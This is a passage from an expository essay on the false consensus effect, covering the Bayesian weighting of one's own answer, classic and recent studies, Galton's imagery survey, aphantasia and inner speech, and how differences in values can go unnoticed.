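With a flat prior and twenty other answers, her own should move the estimate by 1/23, or about 4 points. (Krueger and Clement give 1/22 because they count twenty answers in all.) Her answer counts exactly as much as any one of the others. Knowing it by introspection is a reason for her to be confident about what she wants, but it has no bearing on how many people agree with her.

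### When the group may be different

So far the manager has been estimating the preferences of a group she belongs to. But she probably earns more than her staff, so she may doubt that they resemble her. Let p be the probability that they do. If they do, her own answer counts as before. If they don't, and their preferences are otherwise independent of hers, her answer shouldn't change her estimate. Averaging over the two possibilities gives a gap of p/(a + b + 1), p times its former size. With a = b = 4 and an even chance that her staff resemble her, the gap falls from 11 points to between 5 and 6.

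This shows how much her doubt should reduce the weight she gives her own answer, but it doesn't solve the reference class problem, since she still has to judge p. Hoch found that the right weight varied a great deal with the group, and that far more people relied too much on their own answers when predicting American consumers than when predicting fellow students or their own spouses. According to Dawes, the business students' answers in Hoch's study were negatively related to those of consumers. The students should therefore have moved their estimates away from their own answers, which the formula with p doesn't allow for.

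### Why most people are a fair guide on most questions

Self-validity is the correlation between a person's answers to many questions and how common those answers are in the population. Most people have positive self-validity because they are in the majority on most questions.

In an example from Krueger and Clement, 70 per cent of film-goers like Actor A, 70 per cent like B, 30 per cent like C and 30 per cent like D, and liking one actor has no bearing on liking another. The most common pattern is to like A and B and dislike C and D. The 24 per cent of people with this pattern (0.7 to the fourth power) have perfect self-validity. Fewer than 1 per cent have exactly the opposite tastes. In all, 65 per cent of people have positive self-validity, 8 per cent have negative and 18 per cent have zero. The remaining 9 per cent like all four actors or none, so the correlation is undefined.

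Positive self-validity justifies leaning towards one's own answers, but not very far. Suppose a woman likes actors A, B and C but not D. She doesn't know that she is in the minority about C, so her best policy is to assume that most people agree with her about all four. If she estimates that 80 per cent of people like each actor she likes and 20 per cent like D, she will be wrong by 20 points on average, which is no better than guessing 50 per cent every time. If she estimates 60 and 40 per cent instead, she will be wrong by 15 points on average. The 80 per cent estimates illustrate what Krueger and Clement call the truly false consensus effect, which is social projection beyond what the evidence of one's own case warrants.

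### Why a whole set of values is harder to infer

Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, imagines two tourists choosing between two unfamiliar foods. The first is inclined to choose food A and wonders what the other will choose. Suppose he knows that 70 per cent of people prefer one of the foods, but not which one. His own inclination makes it 70 per cent likely that A is the food most people prefer. The probability that the other tourist also prefers A is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58.

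The same sum gives the probability, 0.58, that two random people agree on a question that splits 70 to 30, since they may both be in the majority or both in the minority. If there are ten such questions, and a person's answer to one is independent of their answers to the rest, two random people will agree on about six of the ten on average. The probability that they agree on all ten is 0.58 to the tenth power, or about 0.4 per cent. Even someone who takes the majority view every time gives the same ten answers as only about 3 per cent of people. If the questions split 90 to 10 instead, two random people agree on any one with probability 0.82, but the probability that they agree on all ten is only about 14 per cent.

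People's answers to different questions are often related, so whole sets of values probably match more often than this. If the answer to one question settled all the others, two people would agree on all ten as often as they agree on one, with probability 0.58. Real values presumably fall somewhere in between. But people's values also include how they rank them, and ranking ten values settles 45 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are related too, since someone who ranks family above work and work above leisure must rank family above leisure, but they still leave plenty of room for disagreement. The manager could be right about what most of her staff want on each question and still find that none of them wants the same combination as she does.

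### Testing the assumptions

The calculation treats one's own answer as a random draw from the group, but the manager's answer was not chosen at random. Dawes replies that we have no reason to think a person's own response is more or less informative about the group than another person's. Krueger and Clement similarly say that someone we know nothing in particular about is as representative as anyone else.

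People know a great deal about themselves, and some of it may suggest that their own answer is a poor guide to other people's. If Ruth, a translator, thinks she loves solitude because her childhood was crowded, she should give her answer less weight when she estimates what other translators want. She can check her estimate by asking whether she would draw the same conclusion from a stranger with the same answer and the same history.

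Other people's answers have to be a fair sample too. If Ruth chose her twenty friends partly because they like quiet evenings, their answers don't count as twenty independent draws. The same is true of twenty published essays in praise of solitude.

The prior must not already include one's own answer. If Ruth starts out expecting translators to love solitude because she does, and then raises her estimate after consulting her own feelings, she has counted her own answer twice. This mistake is easy to make because she has always known what she likes when thinking about other people.

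Second, the prior should include what one has already learned about other people. A flat prior suits someone who has never met anybody else. Krueger and Clement call it the most cautious choice under complete uncertainty, but it is hardly cautious when two people who differ only in their own answer end up with estimates 33 points apart.

Their data suggest a smaller figure. They used 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry" and "I work under a great deal of tension". On average, about 50 per cent of the general population agreed with a statement, with a standard deviation of 16 points across statements. If all we knew about a statement was that it came from this list, our estimate of the percentage who agree should be about 10 points higher if a random adult agreed with it than if that adult disagreed. This gap, which is the variance of the proportions who agreed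 (0.16 squared) divided by 0.25, is close to the result for a = b = 4. But they had left out statements that more than 80 per cent or fewer than 20 per cent agreed with, and including them would have widened the gap. Most of the statements were also about habits and feelings, not values.

We can also estimate how much weight the subjects' own answers deserved. On these 40 statements, a random adult should have a self-validity of about 0.32. The subjects, students at Brown University, averaged 0.18, perhaps because they were not typical American adults. That cuts the gap to about 6 points, as if p, the probability that the general population resembled them, were a little over a half.

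One's own answer should count for about as much as one stranger's answer from the same group, which makes it weak evidence. For someone who already has a rough idea of the share, this probably means a gap of 6 to 11 points before anyone else has answered, and a few points after twenty people have. One's own answer is somewhat more useful for guessing which side the majority is on. With a = b = 4, the manager's preference for the holiday raises the probability that most employees share it from 50 to 64 per cent, so if she has to guess, she should guess that most of them agree with her, but she shouldn't be surprised if they don't.

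## How much people let their own answer count

Psychologists have measured how much weight people give their own answers since at least 1931, when Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating also expected more cheating from other students. More than a hundred later studies found the same pattern on other questions, but it is harder to tell how much of this pattern is a mistake.

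### The studies of 1977

In *The “False Consensus Effect”* (1977), Ross, Greene and House had 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there. You honestly say that you do. He then says a crew has filmed you and asks you to sign a release so that the chain can use the film in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, and then said what they would do. The other stories were about writing a term paper alone or in a group that shared one grade, paying or contesting a speeding fine, and voting on money for the space programme.

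| Choice | Students who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write the paper alone | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay the fine | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Cut back the space programme | 40% | 48% | 39% |

Averaged over the four stories, students who would make the choice estimated that 65.7 per cent of their peers would too, while students who would not make it estimated 48.5 per cent. This 17-point gap is the false consensus effect.

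The effect is a difference between two groups of people, though writers often describe it more simply. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines it as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviour. That definition doesn't fit the students who wanted to write their papers alone, because they underestimated how many agreed with them. If the readers of each story were a fair sample of their peers, students in the minority overestimated their support in all four stories, by 19 points on average. Students in the majority overestimated theirs in two stories and underestimated it in the other two, and their errors nearly cancelled out.

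SPSP, an American society for personality and social psychologists, also says the effect is much stronger among people in the minority. This difference would appear even if everyone reasoned well. Suppose nobody knows which side of a question is more popular, and everyone guesses that 60 per cent of people agree with them. If the true split is 80 to 20, the majority's guess will be 20 points too low and the minority's 40 points too high.

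Ross and colleagues then asked another 80 students a list of personal questions and could use 34 of them. On 32 of these, students who put themselves in a category thought it more common among college students than the others did. The size of the gap varied widely. Supporters of women's liberation estimated that 57 per cent of students supported it, while non-supporters estimated 33 per cent. Students who preferred being alone estimated that 36 per cent shared that preference, and those who preferred company estimated 31 per cent, a difference that could easily have been chance. Questions about everyday activities, such as playing tennis or watching television, showed no reliable effect.

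In the best-known experiment, 80 students had to make a real choice. An experimenter asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board, which read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to record how people reacted. They could refuse and still receive their course credit. Of those offered the "Repent" board, half agreed, and they estimated that 63.5 per cent of students would agree. Those who refused estimated 23.3 per cent. For "Eat at Joe's" the estimates were 60.8 and 43.3 per cent. (Nobody had to take the walk, since the experimenter explained the real purpose once they had answered.)

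Ross and colleagues also asked the students to rate two supposed earlier participants, one who had worn the board and one who had refused, on eight traits such as shyness and cooperativeness. A rating of zero meant that they had no reason to think the person differed from the average. Among students who had refused, the ratings' total distance from zero was about 140 points for the wearer but only 107 for the fellow refuser. Among students who had agreed, the totals were about 120 for the wearer and 125 for the refuser, so they drew about equally strong conclusions about character from either choice.

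Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how common each student thought the choices were. People can reasonably infer more about someone's character from a rare choice than from a common one. But a person who underestimates how many people disagree with them will infer too much about the character of those who do. Alexander and his housemate each thought their own need was ordinary and the other's was a quirk, and the refusers seem to have thought similarly about the wearers.

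### Replications and newer studies

The effect is very reliable. According to Zubrod and colleagues, a 1985 analysis by Brian Mullen and others combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect overall. It was larger when people answered only a few questions and when they estimated other people's choices before making their own. FORRT's *The “false consensus effect”*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication of the 1977 paper, from the large Many Labs 2 project of 2018, and records it as successful. People who made a choice again tended to give higher estimates of how many others would make it than people who chose differently.

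Researchers have since looked beyond students. In 2024, Furnas and LaPira reported that the opinions lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites attributed to the public systematically reflected their own, though such people have more reason than most to know what the public thinks. In 2025, Steiner and colleagues found that people who overestimated how many others shared their political preferences were more likely to express populist attitudes and to distrust political elites. Perhaps people who believe that most of the country agrees with them conclude that politicians must be ignoring the public. But people who already distrust politicians may also like to think that the country is on their side, and the correlation doesn't show which came first.

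### Is the gap too wide?

These results establish that people's estimates lean towards their own answers, but Dawes objected that the estimates should lean that way. If people start with a flat prior, the estimates of those who gave opposite answers can reasonably differ by 33 points. The average gap in the four stories was only 17 points, which is what we would expect from students whose prior was worth about five earlier answers. A prior that weak is reasonable, since few of them can have known much about how people respond to a camera crew outside a supermarket. So the gap doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

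The 40-point gap for the "Repent" board is harder to defend, but not impossible. A student who expected almost everyone to make the same choice, but didn't know which, could reasonably have moved their estimate further than a flat prior allows. Some of the 40 points may also be chance, since there were only 20 students on each side and the gap for the other board was less than half as wide.

Comparing the two groups has a further weakness, because their members differ in more than their own answer. Students who were willing to wear the board may have had bolder friends, and so have seen more people do similar things. Part of the gap would then come from what each group had seen other people do. To show that people give their own answer too much weight, a researcher has to control what participants know about others or test them on many questions whose true answers are known, and Krueger and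 Clement did both.

### Warnings, strangers and twenty sandwich boards

In their first experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with each of the 40 personality statements, and later estimated how many people in general would agree. Some first read a warning that people who agree with a statement usually estimate too high and people who disagree usually estimate too low. Some saw the true percentage after every estimate, some got both the warning and the percentages, and some got neither.

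Without help, students who agreed with a statement gave estimates 12.7 points higher, on average, than students who disagreed. The gap was 12 points with the warning, 11 with the true percentages and 9 with both. These reductions were in the right direction but too small to distinguish from chance. For students as atypical of the population as these, a gap of about 6 points would have been right. They therefore projected too much, but only by a few points, and they had no easy way of knowing how atypical they were. Students whose answers were closer to the population's projected no more than those whose answers were further away.

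Projection did help the students in one respect, since it seems to account for the little they got right about which statements were more popular. The average correlation between their estimates and the true percentages was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

The second experiment compared how much weight people gave their own answer and a stranger's. Ninety-seven students considered the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", and learned whether another student, supposedly picked at random from a database, had agreed with it. When they guessed the stranger's estimate, they expected it to lean towards the stranger's answer about as much as their own estimate leaned towards theirs. But this did not lead them to discount their own answer, which made a difference of 21 points in their final estimates,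 compared with less than 10 for the stranger's.

The clearest comparison is between two groups of students who each had one yes and one no to go on, their own answer and a stranger's, and so should have given about the same estimate. Those who agreed with the statement and met a stranger who disagreed estimated that 59 per cent of people would agree. Those who disagreed and met a stranger who agreed estimated 47 per cent. Differences in what they already knew about other people may explain some of the 12-point gap, but probably not all of it.

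In the third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined learning that one participant had agreed, then three, and finally twenty, with no refusals. At first, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than the others. After twenty imagined agreements the gap was still 15 points, though even people who started with a flat prior should have differed by only about 4. Those who would have refused still thought, on average, that only 52 per cent of students had agreed.

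The students may have underused the strangers' answers because people generally learn too little from small samples, rather than out of extreme self-regard. Another 97 students did the same task with coloured chips from an urn, where their own preferences were irrelevant. Three quarters of them did not change their estimate after drawing one blue chip. After twenty blue chips, they estimated on average that 84 per cent of the chips were blue, when the correct figure was 95. People do seem to make an exception when the sample is themselves. Some of the students who read the strangers' answers may also have suspected a trick, because all twenty strangers had agreed to something those students would have refused.

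### Money and easy information

Krueger and Clement's students had nothing to gain from a good estimate, but Engelmann and Strobel (2001), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, paid people for accuracy. In groups of sixteen, participants made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment at once or wait a month for 10 per cent more. In half the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly selected participants before estimating those of the remaining eleven. In these rounds they gave their own choice less weight than the choices of the others, the reverse of a truly false consensus effect. The other rounds couldn't show whether there was such an effect, because nobody knew what the participants already believed about each other.

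Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, then made the information harder to get. Participants in groups of four each began with 10 euros and decided whether to hold a lottery, which took 2 euros from every member and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. Afterwards they estimated how many of the twelve people in three other groups had chosen a lottery, and earned 15 euros for an exactly correct answer.

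Some participants were told how many lotteries their group had chosen. Others saw only their payoff but could work out the number from its last digit. For example, a payoff of 8 or 18 euros meant one lottery, and 6, 16 or 26 euros meant two. All four members of a group therefore had the same evidence about the group's choices, so those who had chosen a lottery had no reason to give higher estimates than those who hadn't.

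Only groups whose members made different choices are informative here. Of the nine mixed groups that were told the number, one showed a truly false consensus effect and seven leaned the other way. All ten mixed groups that had to work out the number showed the effect, and in six of them the gap was more than a quarter of the scale. Most participants in these ten groups probably never thought of using the payoff as a clue. They spent less time on their estimates than those who had been told the number, though they had more to work out. In the published version, *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (2012), Engelmann and Strobel concluded that people ignore useful information unless it comes "on a silver platter", and blamed poor information processing more than egocentrism.

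That can't be the whole explanation, because Krueger and Clement had also told their students plainly what the strangers had answered, and the students still favoured their own answers. Other differences between the two sets of experiments might matter. Engelmann and Strobel offered money, and their participants estimated the choices of real people in the same session, while Krueger and Clement's students read about strangers from a database or an imagined sample. Using the other participants' choices did not make people more accurate in the lottery experiment. Those who were told the number gave an exactly correct estimate 6 times out of 48, against 10 out of 48 for those who had to work it out. The first group may have relied too heavily on a sample of four.

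Outside the laboratory, evidence about other people's values is usually more like the payoff than the list. A manager who wonders whether her staff want time or money could look at how many of them volunteer for paid overtime. But she has to realize that this figure bears on her question, whereas her own wish for a holiday comes to mind without effort.

### Why people project

Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed an account much like Alexander's and tested it in experiments published in 2004. In their account, people start from their own view and adjust it step by step, but tend to stop too early, once they reach an answer that seems plausible. If so, people would lean further towards their own view when hurried and less when rewarded for accuracy, and Epley's group found both.

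Brain scans offer weaker support. Welborn, Dieffenbach and Lieberman (2023), in *Default egocentrism*, scanned students at the University of California, Los Angeles, while they gave their own views on 30 political issues and estimated those of an ordinary student there. The 23 students with usable scans overestimated support for their own positions by 11 points on a 100-point scale. A computer program trained to tell support from opposition using brain activity recorded while students judged their own views could also do so, better than chance, when they judged the ordinary student's. It was more accurate where students saw more overlap between their own views and the ordinary student's. We would expect this if people use their own attitudes to simulate others'. But thinking about support for a policy might produce similar brain activity regardless of who supports it or how the student arrived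 at that judgement.

Another explanation is that people who disagree have often interpreted the question differently. Ross and colleagues pointed out that a reader of the supermarket story has to imagine the interviewer and the setting. A student who pictures a friendly man and a flattering film is more likely to sign, and also to expect others to sign. Thomas Gilovich tested this idea in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) and found larger effects on questions that left more room for interpretation. When he asked a general and a specific version of the same question, the general version produced the larger effect. People who made different choices had also understood the options differently, in ways that matched their choices.

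Questions about values leave a lot of room for different interpretations. If the manager asks herself whether people would like an extra week's holiday, she may picture a week by the sea in August, while an employee pictures a week at home in February with no money to go anywhere. She might be right that most people would love the week she has in mind. Her mistake is about what the offer means to her staff, and learning that tastes in holidays vary would not correct it.

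People also tend to know others like themselves. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, asked 104 people to say which of ten characteristics, including religious belief and smoking, applied to them, and to estimate how common each was among the people they met in person and in the United States as a whole. The gaps in their estimates for the country closely followed the gaps in their estimates for their own circles, with a correlation of 0.89. If people generalize from their acquaintances, they may be giving their own answer no special weight, and their error may come from an unrepresentative sample. Social media can also skew the sample. Zubrod and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Luzsa and Mayr in which people who saw news feeds that agreed with them, with many visible "likes", overestimated public support for their views.

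People may also project because it is comforting to believe that their choices are normal. Some studies have found more projection when people's self-esteem is under threat. But Krueger and Clement found just as much projection among their students after adjusting for how socially desirable each statement was, so the wish to look good is probably not the main cause. They suggested that "most people are like me" comes to mind automatically, before any reasoning about samples. This would explain why their warning did so little, and it fits the fact that students counted themselves but not a single blue chip. It doesn't explain why Engelmann and Strobel's participants gave other people's choices more weight than their own.

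All these explanations assume that people's own answers influence their estimates, but the influence could also run the other way, since people often do what they think others do. In 1985, McCauley and colleagues studied a case where this couldn't happen, because believing that most kidney transplants succeed doesn't make a patient's own transplant succeed. They found that patients whose transplants had succeeded gave higher estimates of the success rate than patients whose transplants had failed or who were still waiting for one.

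### Errors in the opposite direction

People who hold a view sometimes think it is less common than other people do. Psychologists call this false uniqueness, although some use the term for underestimating how many people share one's good qualities. One proposed explanation is that people enjoy feeling special for having a desirable quality, but the evidence for it is inconsistent.

Galesic and colleagues found that the wording of a question can be enough to produce false uniqueness. When the question asked what percentage of people had lacked money for food at some point in the past year, those who had lacked it gave lower estimates than other people did. When it asked what percentage had not lacked it, their answers implied that the problem was more common than others thought. Only about six people who had lacked money for food answered each version, so this result is weak evidence by itself,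 but several other characteristics showed a similar pattern.

Their explanation is that people try to recall everyone they know in the category they are asked about, and miss some. Suppose half of a woman's acquaintances smoke, and she recalls only four fifths of any group. Asked what percentage of people smoke, she says 40. Asked what percentage do not smoke, she also says 40, which implies that 60 per cent do. Her two estimates of the smoking rate differ by 20 points, though her beliefs about smoking haven't changed. The two kinds of question that researchers use most often both produced false consensus on average, so incomplete recall doesn't explain the effect away, but it is a reason to distrust a small gap on a single question.

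In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group are wrong about what most of them think. The story of the speeding fine is a mild example, because 54 per cent would have contested the fine but both groups thought that most people would pay. The same answers show a false consensus effect. Those who would pay estimated that 72 per cent of people would pay, while those who would contest the fine estimated 52 per cent. People's own answers can influence their estimates, but not enough for them to see that they are in the majority.

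When people give their own answer too little weight, it is usually because others behave in public in ways that hide what they think. In a study published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Each student could see others drinking cheerfully at parties but knew only their own private doubts. What they saw was misleading because many of the others were hiding the same doubts. A student with doubts would have judged the others more accurately if she had given her own feelings more weight.

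## Mental imagery and inner speech as cases of unnoticed difference

The Princeton students misjudged one another because many hid their doubts about drinking. But people can also overlook a large difference that nobody is hiding. The standard example, which Berman used, is mental imagery, or seeing something in the mind's eye.

### Galton's breakfast table

In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Galton described a questionnaire in which he asked people to think of a definite object, such as their breakfast table that morning, and consider the picture that came to mind. He asked whether the image was dim or fairly clear, whether it was as bright as the real scene, whether all the objects were well defined at the same time, and whether the colours of the china, toast and mustard were distinct and natural.

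Galton first asked friends in science, expecting them to give the most accurate answers. Most protested that they knew nothing of mental imagery, and thought him fanciful for taking the phrase literally. One wrote that he could call his memory of a scene an image only "by a figure of speech", because he didn't see it any more than a man sees the thousand lines of Sophocles he can recite. Galton then asked people he met in general society, and many men, even more women, and many children told him that their images were distinct and full of colour. When he pretended not to believe them, they were surprised and described the images in minute detail. He felt that he would have answered the same way if he were describing a scene to a blind man who doubted that anyone could see.

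Galton had therefore made the same mistake as his friends, but in the opposite direction. His article mentions no earlier debate like the one in Berman's example, and he discovered his own disagreement with his friends only by asking them.

Galton's main results came from 100 men, at least half of them distinguished in science or other intellectual work, and 172 boys at Charterhouse, an English boarding school. He had no unit for measuring vividness, so he ranked each group's replies and compared people at the same position. The twelfth man could see his breakfast table as well as if it were in front of him. The fiftieth had a fairly clear image, at least half as bright as the real thing, and the hundredth remembered the table but did not see it. In *Mental Imagery*, another article from the same year, Galton wrote that the cases between the extremes formed "an unbroken series", so it is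 a little misleading to say that he found two kinds of people.

### The percentages and the scientists

*Generalizing From One Example* says Galton found that about 5 per cent of people had perfect eidetic imagery, as clear as actual sight, and 3 per cent had none. Neither figure appears in Galton's *Statistics of Mental Imagery*. About twelve of the 100 men in that paper claimed images comparable to sight, and perhaps seven had none, but Galton warned that these men were not a fair sample. The paper's 172 boys were a better sample, because their science master had collected answers from everyone in his classes, and even the lowest-ranked boys reported a dim image. If 3 per cent of boys had no imagery, the chance of finding no such boy among 172 would be about 1 in 200.

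Galton also concluded that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation". He supposed that vivid mental pictures get in the way of abstract thought, and that people who think hard lose them through disuse. Psychologists repeated this for more than a century.

*Scientists are not deficient in mental imagery* (Brewer and Schommer-Aikins, 2006) reports the results of putting Galton's questions to professors of physics and chemistry at the University of Illinois and to 70 undergraduates. All 35 professors who sent usable replies reported an image, and only two described it as very weak. Their images were slightly less vivid than the students', but the difference could have been due to chance. Brewer and Schommer-Aikins also reexamined Galton's own results. They estimated that 30 to 40 of his 100 men were scientists, far more than the seven or so who reported no image,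 and Galton himself had written that the men were "not very dissimilar" to the boys. They suspect that Galton was so struck by a few replies from his first scientific friends that he never compared the scientists with everyone else. If so, he generalized from a few friends to scientists as a whole, just after learning that his own mind was not typical.

Their replication has a weakness too, because about half of the 72 professors they wrote to did not send a usable reply. Galton knew men without imagery who had not returned his questionnaire, and some Illinois professors without imagery may not have replied either. Still, Galton's published data never supported such a strong claim.

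### Aphantasia and tests that do not rely on reports

Few researchers studied people without mental imagery until the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues described a man who had lost his imagery. After a magazine reported the case, people wrote to say they had never had any, and in 2015 Zeman's group named the condition aphantasia. An online forum about it now has more than 60,000 members.

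Researchers usually measure imagery with a questionnaire in which people picture scenes such as a sunset and rate 16 items from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). The largest prevalence study so far, *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities* (2024), combined the scores of 9,063 people. Of these, 0.9 per cent had the lowest possible score, 3.3 per cent had very faint imagery, 89.7 per cent counted as typical, and 6.1 per cent had imagery about as vivid as sight. Estimates of aphantasia depend heavily on the cut-off. Many researchers also count people with very faint imagery, as *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* does, which would raise the figure here from 0.9 to 4.2 per cent. The "typical" group is also very broad, with average ratings from about 2 to about 4.6.

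These are all reports, and reports may differ more than experiences do. Two people might have the same faint impression, and one might call it a dim image while the other says it is not an image at all. One of Galton's men described impressions so vague and fleeting that he doubted whether he could reasonably call them images. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, researchers also differ over whether to define aphantasia by visual imagery alone, and whether the definition should cover involuntary images as well as deliberate ones.

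Two laboratory tests can help detect differences in mental imagery without relying on people's descriptions of it. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different pattern, say red stripes and green stripes, and the person usually sees only one at a time. Most people who imagine the red pattern beforehand are then more likely to see red. In 2018, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported that imagining a pattern had almost no effect on what a small group of people with aphantasia (little or no visual imagery) saw. The other test measures pupil size. When most people imagine something bright, their pupils narrow slightly. In 2022, Lachlan Kay and colleagues found no sign of this response in people with aphantasia, although their pupils responded normally to real light.

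These results would be hard to explain if people with aphantasia had ordinary images and just described them in an unusual way. But the tests do not show exactly what is missing. In 2025, Shuai Chang and colleagues reported that activity in the early visual cortex of people with aphantasia still carried information about what they were trying to picture. Their brains may form a representation that they do not experience as an image.

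### People with little inner speech

Scientists have made the same assumption about the inner voice. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) quote a paper stating that "we all hear a voice inside our brain". To find out whether differences in inner speech affect what people can do, they compared 46 people who scored in the bottom 20 per cent for inner speech with 47 who scored in roughly the top 29 per cent. They drew both groups from 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think.

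In one task, participants saw five words one at a time and typed them in order. In another, they saw two pictures and judged whether the names rhymed.

| Result | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in order, out of five: unrelated words | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Words recalled in order, out of five: words that sound alike | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Correct on rhymes with similar spelling (sock, clock) | 92% | 84% |
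| Correct on rhymes with different spelling (drawer, door) | 84% | 78% |
| Correct when adding and subtracting by turns, with no cue | 95% | 93% |

The differences in memory and rhyming accuracy were reliable, but the small difference in arithmetic was not. A task with silhouettes of cats and dogs showed no difference. Among people who said they had talked aloud during the memory and rhyming tasks, those with little inner speech did about as well as the rest, though the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

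The participants also estimated how common inner speech is. Those with more of it thought that more people talk to themselves in their heads, which is the false consensus effect again. They did not give higher estimates of how many people see vivid mental images, so a general tendency to attribute more inner experience to others does not explain the result.

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the word "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, replied that they had given no compelling evidence that anyone lacks it altogether. That seems right, since many people in their low-inner-speech group reported having some. Their study shows only that people with less inner speech tend to do worse at certain tasks.

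Better evidence about complete absence might come from descriptive experience sampling, which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random, and describe what they were experiencing just before it went off. According to Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?*, inner speech is present at about a quarter of the beeps, and people who report none are very rare. Some of these people may have inner speech without noticing it, or may mistake it for something else. The article adds that we would expect a real lack to be disabling, because people who lose their inner voice after a stroke have trouble with memory and self-control. But the stroke may have damaged other abilities too, and someone who never had an inner voice has had a lifetime to learn to manage without one.

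Both sides cited findings from Hurlburt's method, and he answered them in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. He argued that the method aims at fidelity to experience, which differs from validating a psychological construct, and that anendophasia is an experience rather than a construct. If he is right, a poor score on a rhyming test cannot show what someone's thinking is like. It can only make it more likely that their report has some basis. Nedergaard and Lupyan accept a similar limit, since they cannot tell whether their two groups differ in inner speech itself or in their awareness of it.

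### How the difference stays hidden

People who have no mental images still learn to say "picture this" and "in my mind's eye", and they use the phrases correctly. As a test, Galton said to people, "I want to tell you about a boat." One young lady immediately saw a large boat pushing off from the shore, full of people, the ladies dressed in white and blue. A man used to philosophising saw nothing definite, because he was deliberately waiting to hear what sort of boat it was. Both understood the sentence, and in an ordinary conversation neither would have had a reason to mention the difference.

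People can also do the same things by different means. Galton reported that one man with only a dim image of his breakfast table could still list the split herrings, the broiled chickens, and the faint green plates with stiff pink flowers. Some men who said they had no mental pictures at all gave lifelike descriptions of what they had seen, and a few such people became Royal Academicians. In the arithmetic task, participants may have made up for having little inner speech. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some of them had tapped one finger for one kind of task and another finger for the other.

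Most people never have occasion to compare their inner experience with anyone else's. Lupyan said in Scientific American's *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head* that until you ask the right questions, you don't know that people vary. Most of the people in Zeman's 2015 study didn't discover that they were unusual until their teens or twenties, through a conversation or something they read. Even close relatives may not find out about each other. Some of Galton's correspondents had always associated letters of the alphabet with colours, but had stopped mentioning it because people laughed at them, and often learned only through his inquiries that others in their family did the same.

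### Berman's conjecture about philosophers

Alexander recounts that Berman read certain passages in a biography of George Berkeley as signs of eidetic imagery, and conjectured that this was why Berkeley was so drawn to the idea that the universe consists of perceptions. Berman also suggested that philosophers who deny the existence of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, have minds that do not easily experience them.

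It is only a conjecture that differences in mental imagery lead philosophers to different theories of the mind, and there are reasons to doubt it. A person who cannot picture toast can still see and taste it, so a lack of imagery gives nobody an obvious reason to deny qualia. Very vivid imagery and a complete lack of it are also too rare to account for most disagreements about the mind, since far more people hold each of the main positions than have either kind of imagery. Even if philosophers' imagery did match their theories, the imagery might not have caused the theories. Galton believed that abstract thinking left the power of visualising "starved by disuse among philosophers". He may have been as wrong about them as he seems to have been about scientists, but a test of the conjecture would have to rule out this effect.

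A good test would measure the imagery of several hundred students before they had studied any philosophy of mind, using the rivalry or pupil test as well as a questionnaire. The researchers would state in advance which views they expected vivid imagers to favour, and ask the students for their views some years later. They would also have to compare students who had the same teachers, because people often pick up their philosophy from whoever taught them. If imagery didn't predict the students' views, the part of Berman's conjecture that concerns imagery would be in doubt. Berkeley's biography can't provide such a test, because its readers already know what he believed.

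### From images to values

The imagery case shows that intelligent people can overlook a large difference for most of their lives, but it doesn't show that people differ as much in their values. Even with imagery, most people who generalize from their own case are right. On the 2024 figures, someone who has mental images and assumes that a stranger has at least some will be right about 99 times in 100, while someone who has none and assumes that a stranger has none either will be wrong about as often.

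Differences in values should also be easier to notice than differences in mental imagery, because one person's mental images don't interfere with anyone else. Alexander and his housemate could have lived together for years without finding out whether the other could picture the kitchen, but they soon quarrelled over noise and dust, even if each misread the other's reasons. Conduct is also part of what it means to value something. If two people would make the same choice in every possible situation, it is hard to see how their values could differ much, although their mental images still might.

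We see other people in only a few situations. Two colleagues may both fill in their expenses honestly for twenty years, one because she thinks cheating is wrong and the other because the firm checks every receipt. The difference will show only if the firm stops checking.

People can also use the same words for different values without noticing, much as they used "mind's eye" for different experiences of imagery. Suppose Anna and her brother Paul both say that family comes first. Anna means living close enough to visit their parents every Sunday. Paul means earning enough to pay for whatever their parents need, even if he has to work abroad. While the parents are healthy, each can take the other's agreement as evidence that their own value is widely shared. Then their mother becomes too frail to live alone. Anna expects Paul to come home, Paul offers to pay for a nurse, and each suspects that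 the other never cared about the family.

Galton got useful answers because he asked about the brightness of the table and the colour of the mustard, as well as whether people had a mental image. Questions about values can be just as specific. Anna would have learned more by asking Paul whether he would turn down a good job abroad than by asking whether he put his family first.

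## Whether introspection shows a person their own values

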